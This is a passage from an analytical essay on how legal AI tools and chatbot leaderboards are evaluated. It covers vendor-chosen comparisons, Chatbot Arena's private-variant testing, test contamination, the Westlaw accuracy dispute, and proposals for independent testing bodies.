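Paxton also left out three of the eleven kinds of question in the public file, which already lacked the six hardest tasks from the original study. The company disclosed this and published its detailed results, which is more than most vendors do. But a lawyer who reads only Paxton AI's sales page, *The Leading AI Solution for Attorneys*, sees the 94% figure without learning about these omissions.

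### Which products to compare

The first version of Magesh and colleagues' study, in May 2024, compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's more limited Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis then advertised, correctly, that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters tool. But Thomson Reuters had a closer competitor, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext (2024), the researchers had asked for access to it several times and Thomson Reuters had refused. When they were later able to test it, Lexis+ AI's rate of accurate answers was only about one and a half times as high.

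A developer can also choose which version of its product to enter. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 such models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The companies received the scores privately and did not have to publish them.

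Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, because each measured rating is partly luck. Suppose *N* variants all have the same true rating β, and the votes give them measured ratings *b*₁ to *b*ₙ that are right on average. Then, for two or more variants,

average of max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) > β

If luck typically moves a rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation on a normal curve), the best of 27 equally good variants will look about 20 points better than it is.

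Singh and colleagues checked this on the site by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but such chance differences are why a company gains from picking the higher score. Arena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. The simulated boosts of 50 to 100 points depended on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' ratings would differ. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in.

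Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a model that really is better at winning votes. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to human preferences. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Companies can also train on the questions that Arena's users ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tests. An AI judge picked the winners, so the gain with human voters could differ.

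Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and made five recommendations. Arena adopted some of them in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private scores still go only to the developer, which may withdraw a model |
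| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters more fairly | Mostly equal chances, with more exposure for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena has also dealt with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a ranking before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Since September 2025, the site has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

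A separate concern is that Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers whose models it ranks, as well as to other businesses. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena would lose a lot of income if the biggest developers stopped buying, though their payments need not affect its rankings.

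### Why the Westlaw dispute remains open

In the second version of the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Guha and colleagues convert this to an error rate of 10%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 33%, because the other 25% of answers in the Stanford study were incomplete. The company's 90% should be compared with 67% if it counted incomplete answers as accurate, or with 42% if it counted them as inaccurate.

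Mike Dahn, who wrote the company's reply, thought the gap might come from the questions, some of which were kinds that customers rarely or never ask. That is plausible for the study as a whole, but the tools did best on the oddest questions, the ones with false premises, so removing those would not have raised the tools' scores. Dahn also described a grading process in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, but he did not publish the questions or the grading instructions.

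The two sets of questions and two grading schemes can be combined in four ways, but the public has results for only two.

| | Academic grading | Company grading |
|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 42% accurate | unknown |
| Company questions | unknown | about 90% accurate |

If the tool's answers to the company's questions scored 85% under the academic grading scheme, the choice of questions would explain most of the gap, whereas a score of 50% would mean that the grading explained most of it. Testing the tool today wouldn't settle this because the product has changed since 2024, so Thomson Reuters would have to release its old questions, answers and grades.

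### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

The academics published their test, so anyone can look for mistakes in it. Publication also lets other researchers improve a test, but it allows the questions to end up in a model's training text. Suppose a model would get a proportion *p* of new questions right, and it has memorised the answers to a proportion *c* of the test. Its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

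A model that would get 60% of new questions right scores 72% if it has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Developers can cause this without intending to cheat, because they collect training text from the web. A tester who publishes everything therefore has to write new questions for the next round, which is expensive in law.

Keeping test questions secret protects them, but it can hide mistakes like the impossible criteria in Harvey's private tasks. A sensible compromise is to publish part of the test and keep the rest private, as Vals AI does with its scenarios about civil legal problems. If a model does much better on the public part than on an equally hard private one, it has probably seen the public questions.

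Testing a chatbot also reveals the test questions to its developer if the developer runs the model itself. Singh and colleagues note that such developers receive every question Arena's users send to their models. A tester therefore has to rely on the developer not to keep the questions or train on them.

### Who could do the testing

Guha and colleagues compare four kinds of tester and find that those with money and access tend to have conflicts of interest, while the more independent ones lack money or technical skill.

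| Tester | Expertise | Access | Money | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell legal AI | Strong technical staff | Their own products, though client secrecy may hide how customers use them | Usually enough | They profit from good results |
| Law firms | Know the work and what clients need | Real files and the tools they pay for | Large firms have it, small ones don't | Rivals gain if a firm shares what it learns |
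| Academics | Good at designing tests, but see little of daily practice | Often need the seller's permission | Little | Small financial stake, but journals prefer new tests to repeats |
| Public bodies | Little technical skill | Could gain it through regulation | State regulators have little | Fewest commercial interests |

Sellers have a stake in the results even when they do good work. Thomson Reuters built realistic tasks for CoCoBench but announced results only for its own product. Academics are not fully independent either. Two of Guha's co-authors, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, also helped write the disputed Westlaw study, and Manning advises several AI companies.

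Vals AI and Arena belong to a fifth group, companies whose business is testing. They have the skills and a reason to repeat their tests, which academics often lack, but some of their customers are companies they rank.

Client confidentiality also limits every tester. The most realistic questions are in law firms' files, and lawyers mostly can't share them. Removing names may not be enough, since the facts of an unusual company purchase can identify the buyer. Invented cases avoid this problem but tend to be tidier than real ones.

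Researchers can also struggle to get access to the tools and legal texts they need. Most legal AI companies sell only to firms and other institutions, and don't offer a way to send thousands of questions automatically. In the United States, a few companies control comprehensive collections of cases and statutes, and two of the largest, Westlaw and LexisNexis, belong to companies that sell AI tools.

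Then there is the cost of grading. If two lawyers each spend 15 minutes on every answer, testing ten products on 200 questions takes

200 × 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 1,000 hours

At $300 an hour, a round of testing that takes 1,000 hours costs $300,000, and the law and the products will soon change. Testing only the most popular products would be cheaper, but it would give smaller companies no chance to show that theirs are better.

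### Three ways to organise it

Guha and colleagues don't think any existing institution can do all this, so they propose three arrangements for different budgets, with each budget roughly a tenth of the one before.

The most expensive option is a permanent testing programme run by an independent body. It would be modelled on the face recognition testing that NIST, the US government's standards agency, began in 1994. Companies submit their systems, and NIST tests them on private data and reports how well they work for different groups of people. Buyers use the results, so companies have a reason to take part. A legal version could choose its tasks for the public's benefit and repeat them every year. But recent budget cuts have weakened NIST, and a federal agency may not be the best judge of state law. Face recognition is also much easier to grade than legal work, because two photographs either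 show the same person or they don't.

A medium budget could pay for a consortium. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the procedure, law firms would supply money and graders, and AI companies would give technical help. Bar associations could count grading towards lawyers' required annual training. The precedent is MLPerf, which academics and technology companies set up in 2018 to measure how fast computer hardware runs AI. In its reply to the Stanford study, Thomson Reuters proposed exploring a legal consortium with the researchers. The main danger is that large firms would steer the tests towards their own work and away from evictions or child custody. Members might also want to delay publication so that firms that paid nothing don't benefit straight away.

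The smallest budget would fund grants for narrow tests. Guha and colleagues would spend these grants on testing chatbots that people use without a lawyer, because tenants, unlike large firms, can't test the tools they use. For example, a grant could fund a test of whether popular chatbots give sound advice about bankruptcy in one state. It would be much less likely to pay for repeating the test after the next model comes out.

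Two projects from 2026 resemble parts of these proposals. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a public body, built its test of legal reasoning with Scale AI, which had the technical skill regulators usually lack. Vals AI's test of help with civil legal problems has the focus Guha and colleagues recommend for small grants. But Vals AI's partner on the test is also an investor in the company, so the test is less independent than a grant-funded university test would be.

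### Objections to public tests

Some people in the industry doubt that public tests are worthwhile. Wagner (2025), in *The AI Benchmarking Tightrope*, says that earlier efforts in legal AI have "at best produced mixed results". Companies withdrew from Vals AI's first study, and some participants questioned its methods. Wagner runs a legal technology company, so he has an interest in the results of such tests, but he supports transparency in principle. Withdrawals do make the published scores less informative. A tester could reduce this problem by buying the products as an ordinary customer, if the sellers allow it.

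Buyers can also test products themselves. Thomson Reuters encourages its customers to compare its tools with others, and this may be the best test available to a large firm, because the firm can use its own questions and the current version of each product. But if fifty firms do this separately, each pays for much of the same work, and a lawyer who practises alone learns nothing from their tests.

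The hardest objection to answer is that public tests are too slow. An annual programme would often report on models that companies had already replaced. A tester can reduce the delay by keeping questions and rubrics ready for each new model and having experts grade only a sample of the answers. This requires steady funding between rounds, which a one-off grant does not provide.
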